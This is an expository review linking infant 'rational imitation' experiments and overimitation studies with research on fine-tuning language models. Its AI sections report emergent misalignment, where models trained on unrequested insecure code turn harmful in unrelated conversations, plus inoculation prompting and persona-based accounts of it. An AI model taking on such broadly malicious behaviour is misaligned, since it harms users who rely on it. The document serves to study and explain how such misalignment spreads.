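# How a demonstrator's inferred reasons shape what children and fine-tuned models generalize

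## Copying an action and inferring the reason behind it

In observational learning, what an observer learns from an action depends partly on why the action seems to have happened. Suppose a child watches her father push the kitchen door open with his elbow. If he is carrying a full tray, the tray explains why he used his elbow, and she learns only that the door opens with a push. If his hands are empty, nothing in view explains it, and she may suspect that the elbow matters. Perhaps the paint is wet, or perhaps people in this house open that door that way. She has a reason to use her own elbow the next day only in the second case, even though his movement was the same in both.

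Developmental psychologists have tested infants and young children in situations of this kind, and a similar pattern has appeared in training language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Models that learn from examples of insecure computer code often become harmful in unrelated conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah note in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that this does not happen when the user in the examples explicitly asks for insecure code. In both settings, the behaviour stays the same while its apparent reason changes, which raises the question of what the learner carries into new situations.

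The demonstrator is whoever the learner learns from, such as the father at the door or the assistant whose replies appear in a model's training examples. Psychologists distinguish two ways of learning from a demonstrator, emulation and imitation. *Social learning in humans and other animals* defines emulation as learning only the goal and finding one's own way to reach it, typically by trial and error. In imitation, the observer also copies the sequence of actions. A child who opens the door with her elbow because her father did is imitating him, while one who pushes it open with her hand is emulating him.

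These definitions describe what the learner does but leave open what it has understood. *The direct perception hypothesis* reports a long disagreement over whether emulation involves any grasp of the demonstrator's goal, since an observer could reproduce a visible result without considering that goal. However, 18-month-olds complete actions that they have only seen fail, when they have seen no result to reproduce. Infants of 14 months also emulate more often when the reason for a movement is clear to them. In the best-known test, an adult switches on a lamp with her forehead.

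A learner generalizes when it carries what it has learned over to situations other than those it learned in. Cognitive scientists commonly use "generalization" to mean abstraction and concept learning, according to *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024), whereas in machine learning the term covers performance on material from outside the training domain. Under either usage, the question for both the elbow and the insecure code is how far a behaviour spreads beyond the situation where the learner met it.

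### Explaining away

The reasoning about the tray is an example of explaining away, in which finding one cause of an observation weakens the evidence for other causes. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) illustrates this with a wet lawn. The owner of a new sprinkler system sees damp grass in the morning and assumes that the sprinklers ran. The owner then reads in the newspaper that it rained overnight and becomes less confident that they did. Rain doesn't stop sprinklers from running, so both could have happened, but either would be enough to wet the grass. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, retold in *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (2013), a man learns that his burglar alarm has gone off and then that there has been an earthquake, which could also have triggered it.

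The idea comes from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how ordinary people explain behaviour. *The Correspondence Bias* (Gilbert and Malone, 1995) introduces the field with the example of an aunt who treats her two nephews very differently after one breaks a vase by accident and the other breaks an equally expensive one on purpose. Edward Jones and Keith Davis formalized the underlying rule in 1965. Two years later, Harold Kelley extended it as the discounting principle, which says that an observer should not attribute an action to someone's character when the situation offers another plausible cause. *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle* (Pirok, 1983) quotes Kelley's later wording, that the role of a cause is "discounted if other causes are also present".

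Psychologists often use "discounting" and "explaining away" interchangeably, but Khemlani and Oppenheimer distinguish them by the observer's final confidence in a cause. The lawn's owner has some initial confidence that the sprinklers ran, and seeing the damp grass raises it. If learning about the rain returns that confidence to its initial level, the owner has explained the sprinklers away. If it falls below that level, the owner has discounted them. How far confidence should fall depends on how common each cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many there are. For example, holding a cup explains a father's use of his elbow less well than carrying a tray does, because the cup leaves him a free hand.

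People follow the principle only in part. In a 1967 experiment that Gilbert and Malone describe, Jones and Victor Harris gave students essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some students heard that the writer had chosen a side freely, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. The assignment fully explained the essay, but students still attributed some of its attitude to the writer, though much less than when the choice had been free. A child or model that generalizes a little from behaviour that circumstances fully explain is therefore doing no worse than these students did.

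Researchers also disagree about how people arrive at the answer. *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* proposes that people take a shortcut, called the principle of minimal causation, in which they look for causes until they have enough to account for the event and ignore the rest. Someone who reasons this way never weighs the sprinklers against the rain, but may reach much the same conclusion as someone who does.

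### How a language model learns from examples

A language model is a network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict a vast body of text. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

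In supervised fine-tuning each example consists of a prompt and a response that somebody wants the model to give. The model reads the prompt and then the response, one token at a time. At each step of the response, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and takes the negative logarithm of it. This is the loss. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. For a prompt P and a response with tokens r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total is

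L = −[log p(r₁ | P) + log p(r₂ | P, r₁) + log p(r₃ | P, r₁, r₂) + …]

where p(r₁ | P) stands for the probability of r₁ given P. The program then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next examples.

The sum has no terms for the prompt's own tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual justification that the model should learn to answer the question, and that loss on the question itself wastes training signal. This is a convention, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues for giving prompt tokens some weight too. Even under the convention, the prompt has a large influence because every probability in the sum is conditional on it. A request for insecure code makes insecure code a more likely reply even before training, so the loss is smaller and training changes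 the weights less. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that certain training prompts limit how far a behaviour spreads because a less surprising response requires less overall change to the model.

These prompts are often system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation to set how the model should behave, such as "You always speak in Spanish." Developers can attach one to every training example and leave it out when people use the model. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt until it accepted all the harmful requests it was given. Adding a system prompt that told it to refuse lowered acceptance to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. A system prompt that told the original model to comply raised its acceptance from zero to 76.1%. Instructions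 can therefore change a model's behaviour a lot, but they do not fully override the tendencies left by training.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying supplied ones, and a scoring procedure, such as a human rater or a program that runs tests on code, scores each one. The update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Marks and colleagues describe how developers use this method to turn a text predictor into an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and weakening inaccurate or harmful ones. The closest equivalent to a demonstrator is the model itself just before the update. The prompt also influences which responses the model writes, which may be one reason findings do not transfer neatly between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Mallen, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI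 safety research, points out that general prompts about misbehaviour have worked well in reinforcement learning, while supervised fine-tuning has needed prompts that describe the particular misbehaviour.

### Context, reasons and the use of reasons

A child who copies her father's use of his elbow less often after seeing the tray may not have understood why he used it. Saying that she understood combines three claims: her behaviour depends on the context, she represents her father's reason, and she uses that reason to decide how far to generalize. The first could be true without the other two, and the first two could be true without the third.

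Showing that behaviour depends on context is comparatively easy. The experimenter keeps the action fixed, varies the situation around it, and compares what learners do afterwards. With a model, however, a behaviour may simply have become tied to the prompt that accompanied it in training. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how narrow a behaviour is by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Testing with only one other prompt can miss the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on odd answers with a prompt that explained them gave misaligned replies only 2% of the time when tested without a system prompt. Under some other system prompts the rate rose to 13%, slightly above the 11% for models trained without the explanatory prompt and tested with no system prompt.

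All of this could happen without anyone inferring a reason. The tray may draw the child's eyes away from the elbow. For models, Zhao and colleagues offer an account based on personas, the stable characters that a model's outputs express, rather than on the demonstrator's reasons. They trained 120 models on four behaviours under 15 system prompts. A behaviour spread more widely when the prompt produced an internal state closer to that of the model's default assistant persona. Distance from the default correlated with narrower spread at 0.72 in one family of models and 0.59 in another.

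Copying is poor evidence that the learner represents a reason, since copying is the behaviour to be explained, so a second measure is necessary. An experimenter might test whether an infant expects the adult to use her hands once they are free, and can simply ask an older child. *Beyond rational imitation* starts from Allen Newell's principle that an agent will select an action if it knows that the action leads to one of its goals. A learner who explains a demonstrator's behaviour this way must keep track of the demonstrator's goal, what the demonstrator knows, and what prevented the easier action.

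In a model, researchers can look for inferred reasons in the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it reads. Zhao and colleagues used activation patching, in which researchers overwrite some of one model's activations with another's to see whether its behaviour changes. They put the original model's activations back into the fine-tuned one. For behaviours that had stayed narrow, patching removed more of the behaviour at the system prompt. For behaviours that had spread, it had a larger effect at the tokens that introduce every assistant reply. This is good evidence about which parts of the text support the behaviour, but little evidence about reasons. An internal signal for malice, for example, would be more relevant if it were strong while the model trained on unrequested insecure code and weak when the user had asked for it. Marks and colleagues cite experiments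 in which researchers amplified internal features for secrecy or sarcasm and the assistant became secretive or sarcastic. So models do have representations of character traits that affect what they write, but these experiments don't show whether training examples engage them as explanations.

The claim that the learner uses the reason is the hardest to establish. It requires changing the apparent reason, and as little else as possible, then testing the learner in a new situation. Tan and colleagues came fairly close with a placebo prompt. A system prompt describing a model whose code often contains a subtle error largely prevented broad misalignment, while a prompt with very similar wording but no mention of errors did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also reports more protection from prompts that elicit the trait than from placebos, and some of that protection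 remained when the prompt was present at test. If the model had only learned to misbehave when given its training prompt, the prompt should have brought the misbehaviour back.

These controls show that the prompt's meaning matters, but not that the model infers a reason. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) derives explaining away from the training arithmetic alone. It compares the log-probability of a response with and without an instruction that requests the unwanted trait. The instruction already accounts for any increase in probability, so the weight update need not attribute that increase to the trait. Marks and colleagues give a more psychological account, in which training on a response makes the assistant more like a character who would give that response to that prompt. Writing insecure code unasked suggests malice, among other possibilities, whereas writing it on request suggests only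 obedience. The two accounts make the same prediction for the insecure-code examples, but they should differ when a prompt gives an innocent reason for the response without making it much more probable before training. The behaviour should then stay narrow under the psychological account, while under the arithmetic account the prompt should do little to stop it from spreading.

### Differences between the learners

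An infant in a laboratory sees a live adult perform an action a few times, whereas a fine-tuned model may train on thousands of examples. One of the datasets that Tan and colleagues built contains 6,000 samples of insecure code and 6,000 of secure code. An infant who wants the light on and finds her hands free may also ignore the adult's method. A model in supervised fine-tuning cannot do this, because every update pushes it towards the response in the example, regardless of the reason stated in the prompt.

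Researchers studying infants mostly test whether the child copies the odd action at all, while those studying models usually assume the copying and measure how far its effects spread. For example, the models that Tan and colleagues protected against broad misalignment still showed the narrow behaviour from their training, even without the protective prompt.

Children and fine-tuned models also relate to the demonstrator differently. A child watches someone else, and has reason to copy him less if she decides he is careless or unkind. A model learns to produce the assistant's replies itself, and continues in that role after training. If Marks and colleagues are right, evidence that the assistant in the examples is malicious makes the model more malicious.

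## The lamp switched on with the forehead

The head-touch task began as a test of memory. *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay* (Meltzoff, 1988) tested whether 14-month-olds could reproduce an action a week after watching it, without having had a chance to try it. An adult showed 12 infants one action with each of six objects. Five of the actions were ordinary, such as shaking a plastic egg or pushing a button. For the sixth, the adult leaned forward from the waist and touched a translucent panel on a box with the top of his forehead, and a bulb behind the panel lit up. A week later, 8 of the 12 infants touched the panel with their own foreheads or strained to within about 10 centimetres of it. None of 24 other infants did, although half of them had seen the adult hold the sides of the box while a foot switch turned on the light.

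Infants hardly ever touch a panel with their heads unprompted, so a head touch is good evidence that a child is copying someone. It is also an odd action to copy, because using a hand is easier. Meltzoff had disconnected the light for the second visit so that it could not remind the infants of the demonstration. An infant who pressed the panel by hand therefore saw nothing happen. Some infants may have tried their heads for that reason, though those who copied took only about three seconds on average.

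### The argument from free hands

In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (2001), Gergely, Bekkering and Király suspected that Meltzoff's infants had noticed the adult's idle hands. György Gergely had already studied how infants react to inefficient actions, using an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a rectangle to reach a larger circle. The researchers then removed the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took the direct path, and longer looking usually means that an event is unexpected. Gergely and Gergely Csibra explained this with the principle of rational action, which holds that an agent will reach its goal by the most efficient action the situation allows. *Beyond rational imitation* points out that an observer using this principle can infer the goal, the action or the constraints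 on the agent from the other two.

Rational imitation is the hypothesis that infants copy an unusual means only when the situation did not force it on the demonstrator. Suppose an infant sees that the adult wants the lamp lit and that her hands are resting on the table. Pressing with a hand would be easiest, so an adult who acts efficiently must have some reason to use her head instead. The infant cannot see the reason, but using the head may have an advantage, so it is worth trying. If the adult is clutching a blanket around herself, the blanket explains why she used her head, just as the tray explained the father's elbow. The infant's own hands are free, so the most efficient choice for her is to press the lamp with one of them.

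To test it, the researchers had an adult say she was cold and ask for a blanket. In front of 14 infants, she held the blanket closed with both hands. In front of another 13, she let it hang from her shoulders and kept her hands in view. She then lit a lamp with her forehead three times. When the infants returned a week later, 69% of those who had seen her hands free copied the head touch, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. (The 2001 text prints 75% and 27%, but its counts and test statistic fit 9 of 13 infants and 3 of 14, which match the percentages quoted in later papers.) The reported p-value was below .013, meaning that if the blanket made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than 13 of 1,000 experiments. But the result depended on very few infants. If one fewer had copied her in the free-hands group and one more in the other group,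 the p-value would have been about .09, above the usual limit of .05.

Forgetting does not seem to explain the low rate of copying in the blanket group. Of the 11 infants who did not copy the adult, 6 pointed at her, often smiling or giggling, so they probably remembered her trick.

The copiers' behavior is harder to reconcile with the argument. Every infant in both groups pressed the lamp by hand at least once, and it lit up each time. Nine of the 12 copiers did this before using their heads, so they used their heads even though they had just learned that a hand was enough. Gergely and colleagues guessed that the infants might have been reminding the adult of her funny action or trying to discover what was good about it.

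### Distraction by the blanket

The two groups in this experiment differed in what they saw as well as in the reasons they could infer. An adult wrapped in a blanket up to the neck is a strange sight, and infants who stare at the blanket may notice less of what she does with her head. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues tested this idea in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) with 58 infants in four groups. Two groups repeated the original comparison, with similar results. When the adult's hands were free, 10 of 14 infants (71.4%) copied her, compared with 4 of 14 (28.6%) when she was holding the blanket.

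For a third group, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket before the five-minute warm-up. She kicked a ball to the infant instead of throwing it, and relied on the parent's help once they sat down at the table. This gave the infants time to get used to the blanket before she bent over the lamp. They had also seen ample evidence that she could not use her hands, so rational imitation predicts little copying. But 11 of the 15 infants (73.3%) copied her, about as many as when her hands were free.

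A fourth group saw a demonstrator whose hands were free, with two boxes bearing red smiley faces beside the lamp. Of these 15 infants, 8 (53.3%) copied, which did not differ significantly from the rate in either original condition. Beisert and colleagues did find a significant trend when they ranked this group and the two original ones in the order their account predicts, but much of that trend comes from the large gap between the first and last groups. Their case against rational imitation therefore rests mainly on the infants who had grown used to the blanket.

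That result counts against rational imitation, though perhaps not decisively. Infants might think that an adult who plays happily for five minutes without freeing her hands has chosen not to use them. The head touch would then again need a reason, but nobody has shown that infants see it this way.

Direct measurements of attention give the distraction account little support. Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, recorded the eye movements of 34 infants aged 14 months as they watched the two original demonstrations. The infants looked mostly at the head action, and for about the same time in both conditions. But they also copied it about equally often in both, so there was no difference in copying for distraction to explain. The blanket therefore does not always draw infants' eyes away from the head,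 but it may have done so in the laboratories where infants copied less when the demonstrator wore it.

### Matching the adult's posture

Harold Bekkering, one of the three original researchers, later proposed with Markus Paulus and others that watching an action activates the observer's own motor programme for it, if the observer has one. They called this motor resonance. A 14-month-old who bends down to a lamp needs both hands on the table for support. The adult with free hands also had hers on the table, so her posture was one the infants could adopt, but the adult holding the blanket bent down in a way they could not.

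Paulus and his colleagues tested this in 2011 by separating free hands from supporting hands. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes the conditions. In one, a large button fastened the blanket, and the adult's hands hung free beneath it. In another, she held her hands in the air. In a third, she rested them on the table with a soft ball in each. Infants copied most when her hands were on the table, whether empty or holding balls. In a later experiment, the researchers mounted the lamp so that infants could lean towards it without support, and the difference between conditions disappeared, as motor resonance predicts.

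The same group also argued that infants copy only actions with a visible effect. Their two-stage model combined this condition with the requirement of a matching posture. They reported that infants copied less when the lamp stayed dark during the demonstration. They also had an adult in a buttoned blanket press the lamp by hand, fail to light it, and then light it with her head. This gave infants a good reason to use their heads, yet they copied less than after the ordinary demonstration with free hands.

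In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) replied that infants may have misread these scenes. Hands hidden under a blanket can look busy, and a 14-month-old may not know that a button holds cloth together. The adult had used her hands earlier, for example to move her chair, but the infants may not have connected this with what she did at the lamp. In the condition where pressing by hand failed, the researchers also gave the infants a lamp that was switched off. An infant who tried it by hand first, as infants nearly always do, could have concluded that it was broken. Buttelmann and Zmyj also doubted that rational imitation predicts copying in the demonstration without light, since the adult's goal may have changed from lighting the lamp to touching it.

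Motor resonance also has trouble explaining why most of the infants who had grown used to the blanket copied the adult, since her hands were nowhere near the table. Beisert and colleagues can also account for much of the 2011 pattern, because raised hands and a buttoned blanket are unusual sights, while an adult who has stopped playing with two balls is less distracting.

In an early draft of *Relevance-based emulation as a tool for knowledge transmission and technical innovation*, Gergely and Király report an improved version of the experiment with the balls. The adult always rested her hands on the table with a ball in each, so her posture matched the infants'. For 14 infants, the balls lay on small plates. When she briefly lifted her hands, the balls stayed in place, which showed that she didn't need to hold them. For 13 others, there were no plates, so the balls began to roll away and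 she had to grab them. Infants copied the head touch more often when the balls were on plates, with odds about five times as high (p = .054, which fits 9 of 14 infants against 3 of 13). Motor resonance predicts no difference between the groups. Distraction may still predict one, since a ball rolling across a table is likely to catch an infant's eye.

### When the adult addresses the child

By 2013 two of the original researchers had become dissatisfied with their own explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely concede that its appeal to rationality was impossible to falsify, because either result supported it. Not copying counted as evidence that infants preferred the efficient action, and copying a plainly less efficient action counted as evidence that they had inferred a hidden reason for it.

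Their replacement draws on natural pedagogy, Csibra and Gergely's theory that human infants are prepared to learn from adults who address them. Eye contact, speech directed at the child and the child's own name are ostensive cues, signals that mark an act as meant for the learner. On this theory, these cues lead an infant to expect to learn something new and worth knowing, even if she cannot see why it is so. If an object is unfamiliar, she would expect to learn what it is for and how to use it.

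When the adult is holding the blanket, the infant learns that the lamp lights up and that touching it turns it on. The blanket explains why the adult didn't use a hand, so the infant learns nothing more. When the adult's hands are free, efficiency can't explain the use of the head, and the infant also learns a second goal, that one ought to touch this lamp with one's head. Given the lamp, she pursues both goals by whatever means come easily. She presses it by hand because that is the simplest way to touch it, then touches it with her head because that is also part of how one uses it. Unlike the first account, this one explains why infants who have already succeeded by hand go on to use their heads. Király, Csibra and Gergely suggest that the same readiness to learn social norms can lead older children to copy steps that are visibly useless.

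The theory predicts that the adult's free hands should matter only when she addresses the child, and the researchers tested this with 69 infants. In the addressed groups, the adult looked at the infant, called her name and demonstrated the head touch from across a table. In the other groups, the infant was playing with a parent about two metres away when a stranger came in, sounded a buzzer, wrapped herself up, lit the lamp three times and left without looking at the child. All the infants were given the lamp ten minutes later.

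When the adult had addressed them, 11 of 17 infants copied her after seeing her hands free, and 4 of 17 after seeing her hold the blanket. When she had not, the figures were 5 of 17 and 8 of 18. The effect of free hands therefore depended on whether she had addressed the infants (p = .012). Infants in all four groups watched her for similar lengths of time. Those who copied had watched no longer than those who did not, which counts against the simplest version of the distraction account.

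Of the 28 infants counted as copying the adult, only 3 ever touched the lamp with their foreheads, as the adult had done. On their first attempt, 10 used their mouths, 4 their noses and 3 a cheek, and 8 brought their heads near the lamp without touching it. Gergely and Király later found that some infants picked up the lamp and lifted it to their heads. This behavior fits a goal such as "head touches lamp" much better than it fits automatic copying of a movement. However, infants put their mouths to many things, so the 28 may include a few who were not copying anybody.

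In a second experiment, the adult always had her hands free and addressed the infant, to test whether these cues were enough to prompt copying. When she stopped two centimetres short of the lamp and it stayed dark, 1 of 14 infants copied her. When the lamp lit up and the infants came back a week later, 9 of 13 copied her with her in the room and 9 of 18 did so without her. The researchers took the copying in her absence to mean that infants were learning about the lamp rather than trying to please her. The rates with and without her did not differ significantly, but there were so few infants that a fairly large effect of her presence could have gone undetected.

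*Beyond rational imitation* concludes that infants copied only after a demonstration meant for them, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. Altogether, 13 of the 35 infants whom the adult ignored brought their heads to the lamp, compared with 15 of the 34 whom she addressed. Being addressed changed which demonstration infants copied but barely changed how many copied. Part of the change in which demonstration they copied came from the ignored infants, who copied more after seeing the blanket than free hands. For the addressed infants alone, the reported p-value of .018 comes from a one-sided test, and the two-sided value is .037.

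Gergely and Király found that when an adult with free hands lit the lamp twice with her head and twice by hand, only one infant out of about 14 copied the head touch. In the original experiment, many infants used their heads even though they had found out for themselves that a hand works. Perhaps infants infer from the adult's use of her hand that the head is optional, although they may simply copy the easier of the two actions.

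### Experiments that found no difference

Heimann and colleagues tried to replicate the original result and could not. They tested 30 children with an average age of nearly 17 months in a laboratory, and 33 with an average age of 13 months at home or in day care. The children learned the action, as about 46% produced it after the demonstration, compared with 5% of those who had not seen it. But the blanket had no effect. 12 of 26 children copied the action when the adult's hands were visible, and 17 of 37 did when they were covered.

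The adult in the original experiment pretended to be freezing before she wrapped herself in a blanket. Heimann and colleagues left out the shiver and the remark about the cold, so the children saw covered hands without an explanation. That omission could account for the result if infants need to understand why the adult is clutching a blanket before they attribute her use of her head to her occupied hands. But 12-month-olds in an experiment by Norbert Zmyj and colleagues copied selectively without any such remark. Heimann and colleagues report that these infants did so only when the adult's hands were tied to the table, not when they were merely covered. Nine-month-olds showed no difference even when the hands were tied.

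The eye-tracking experiment also did not reproduce the difference in copying. David Buttelmann, its first author, found the effect in another experiment published the same year. Gellén and Buttelmann (2017), in *Fourteen-month-olds adapt their imitative behavior in light of a model’s constraints*, showed 82 infants two odd actions each, one with the adult's hands free and one with them busy, so that most infants could serve as their own comparison. One action was the head touch. In the other, the adult sat on a box to make it light up or play a tune, either while carrying a cardboard box or after setting the cardboard box down beside her.

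Infants copied more often when the adult's hands were free, in roughly 19% of trials against 8% when they were not (p = .02). The design rules out the possibility that one group happened to contain more keen imitators. Infants copied far less than in earlier experiments, however, and the effect appeared only in the 40 who began with a device that lit up. The 30 who began with one that made a sound copied about equally in both conditions, for no obvious reason.

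Each infant saw every demonstration twice, which let Gellén and Buttelmann compare the theories. An infant who has lit the lamp by hand after the first demonstration knows that using the head is inefficient, so an account based purely on efficiency predicts less copying after the second demonstration with free hands. If infants are curious about the adult's intention, her persistence should make them copy more. The distraction account predicts a rise only with busy hands, because the blanket grows familiar, and the motor resonance account predicts no change. Copying rose a little in both conditions. For example, it went from 19% to 27% among infants who saw free hands first, and from 3% to 6% among those who saw busy hands first. These results fit the pure efficiency account worst, but each rise amounts to only a few infants.

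### Chimneys, chimpanzees and dogs

Blankets and posture don't seem to explain the whole effect, because a similar one appeared in a task that involved neither. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) had an adult walk a toy dog up to a small house and make it jump in through the chimney. The door was locked in one condition and open in the other, but it was always open when the infants took their turn. Of the 16 infants who had seen the demonstration with the door open, 13 used the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen it with the door locked.

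The adult's body looked the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on the blanket. But the difference appeared only on the second of two trials, and infants who had seen a locked door may have been drawn to the open one because it was new to them. Schwier and colleagues drew attention to the open door in both conditions before handing over the dog, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

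Chimpanzees raised by humans show a similar pattern. In an experiment that Gellén and Buttelmann used as their model, a person operated devices with her head or foot, or by sitting on them. The chimpanzees copied her in 37.5% of trials when her hands had been free and in 18.8% when her hands had been busy. Even this much copying is notable, because Subiaul (2016), who reviewed research on such apes in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, found them generally good at imitating familiar actions but poor, compared with children, at imitating new ones and those they cannot see themselves perform. Researchers have also reported selective imitation in pet dogs, although others have since offered a simpler explanation.

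These animal results may mean that reasoning about constraints is older and more widespread than human culture, or that the task does not require such reasoning. Beisert and colleagues prefer the second reading because they think an effect found in dogs is unlikely to need a sophisticated grasp of other minds. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the animal results do not prove it, since different species can arrive at the same behaviour in different ways.

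### How much of the effect survives

The table gives the number of children who copied the head touch in each experiment with published counts. For Gellén and Buttelmann, it includes only the first trial of infants who began with the head touch and the lamp.

| Experiment | Hands free | Hands holding or under a blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
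| *Beyond rational imitation*, infant addressed | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| *Beyond rational imitation*, infant ignored | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Gellén and Buttelmann | 4 of 9 (44%) | 0 of 13 (0%) |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

If we exclude the infants whom the adult ignored, 46 of 79 children (58%) copied after seeing free hands and 28 of 95 (29%) after seeing the blanket. These totals don't account for differences in age, delay and procedure, and they omit the eye-tracking experiment, whose 34 infants would probably narrow the gap. Still, a difference of 29 percentage points is a better guess than the 48 points in the original experiment, whose groups were so small that its results are compatible with a difference of anywhere from about 15 to 80 points.

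Groups of this size also make conflicting results likely. If the true difference is 29 points, an experiment with 14 infants in each group will give a statistically significant result only about a third of the time. Raising that to four times out of five would take roughly 42 infants in each group. The failure to replicate with 34 infants is therefore unsurprising. The larger failed replication by Heimann and colleagues makes a difference as large as the original one very unlikely under their procedure, but it could have missed a difference of 20 points.

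The most defensible conclusion is that one-year-olds often copy an odd action less when they can see what forced the adult to do it, and that this depends on details such as whether she speaks to them and how she shows that her hands are busy. This shows that their copying depends on context. The chimney and rolling-ball experiments make it more plausible that infants represent the constraint itself, because neither posture nor a strange outfit can explain the results. But both experiments were small, and in each the scene with the constraint contained something else that might have caught an infant's attention.

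Evidence that infants use the reason to decide what to learn is even weaker. The infants who had spent five minutes with an adult in a blanket had the best chance to see that she couldn't use her hands, yet they copied her as readily as if her hands had been free. Natural pedagogy does not obviously explain this either, since she addressed them throughout and the blanket still explained why she used her head. A larger experiment could combine the five-minute warm-up with the balls on plates, so that infants had time to get used to the adult and her equipment before learning whether she was free to let go.

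## Puzzle boxes with useless steps

Overimitation, the copying of steps that are visibly unnecessary for the result, is the hardest case for the idea that children copy selectively. A four-year-old who pokes a rod into an empty compartment because an adult did so does not seem to be choosing what to copy, unlike an infant who does not copy an adult's head touch when the adult is clutching a blanket.

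The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Nothing forces an adult to tap a box before opening it, so rational imitation predicts that children will copy the tap, just as it predicts they will copy the head touch when the adult's hands are free. Overimitation is puzzling because children can see that the step does nothing and still copy it, sometimes after an adult has told them not to.

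### Children and chimpanzees with the same box

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes an experiment with two boxes of identical design, one opaque and one clear. A bolt covered a hole in the top and a door covered a hole in the front. The demonstrator removed the bolt and pushed a metal rod into the top hole, where it hit a barrier. She then opened the door and used the rod to pull a reward out of a tube. Only the actions at the front were needed to get the reward, and anyone watching her use the clear box could see the barrier stop the rod.

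The learners were 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary, who worked for food, and 16 Scottish nursery children aged three and four, who worked for stickers. Each had three turns with each box. Horner and Whiten counted how often each learner put the rod into either hole, and calculated the share of those insertions that went into the useless one. The table gives the median share for each group.

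| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step, using the top hole, when the box was opaque and they could not see what the step did. They mostly dropped it when the box was clear. Those that began with the clear box still ignored the top hole when given the opaque one, so they had apparently learned something about how the box worked. The children used the top hole just as much with either box.

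In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. So in the main experiment, she left the room during the children's turns, told them she could not see them, and said they could do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker. The children still copied her. Each group had only six chimpanzees or eight children, but later experiments have found overimitation in many other children.

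### A hidden cause

A child might infer that a useless step is included because it has an effect she cannot see. Many household objects work this way. A child cannot tell why her mother holds down one button on the washing machine before turning the dial, so she would be unwise to leave that step out.

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) proposed that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as part of how the object works. If so, children should find it hard to stop copying them. The researchers first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. For example, the experimenter tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children who said that the feather was unnecessary. He then used both useful and useless steps to take a toy turtle out of a new, largely transparent object.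 He told the child to get the turtle out however she wanted, and left the room.

The children operated the useless parts much more often than 62 others who had received the training but had not seen him open the objects. Their odds of doing so were about 5 times as high for one object, 22 times for another and 147 times for the third. Children who had done best in training copied as much as the rest.

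The experimenter then told the child that the study was over. He said his assistant might have forgotten to put the turtles back, and asked the child to check while he hurried to get ready for the next participant. Copying fell significantly on only one of the three objects, and even there children operated the useless part about four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration.

In a further experiment, the demonstrator warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra", and told them to do only what they had to. They copied about as often as the children he had not warned. With only about 15 children for each object, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in copying.

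Persistence alone could equally be a sign of habit. Better evidence for a causal belief comes from an experiment using an object with two separate halves and a removable connector. The adult performed a useless step on one half and a useful step on the other. With the connector in place, the first step might affect the second half, but without it the halves did not touch. Children copied the useless step more often when the connector was in place (odds about five times as high, p = .04). Children who copy out of habit, or to please the adult, would have no obvious reason to copy less when the connector is removed.

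The children also did not always copy the adult's exact movements. One of the useless steps was to turn a metal cage, and the adult sometimes did this with an awkward handle close to the axis. Of the children who copied him after seeing this, 78% found an easier grip. They followed his sequence of steps but turned the cage in their own way.

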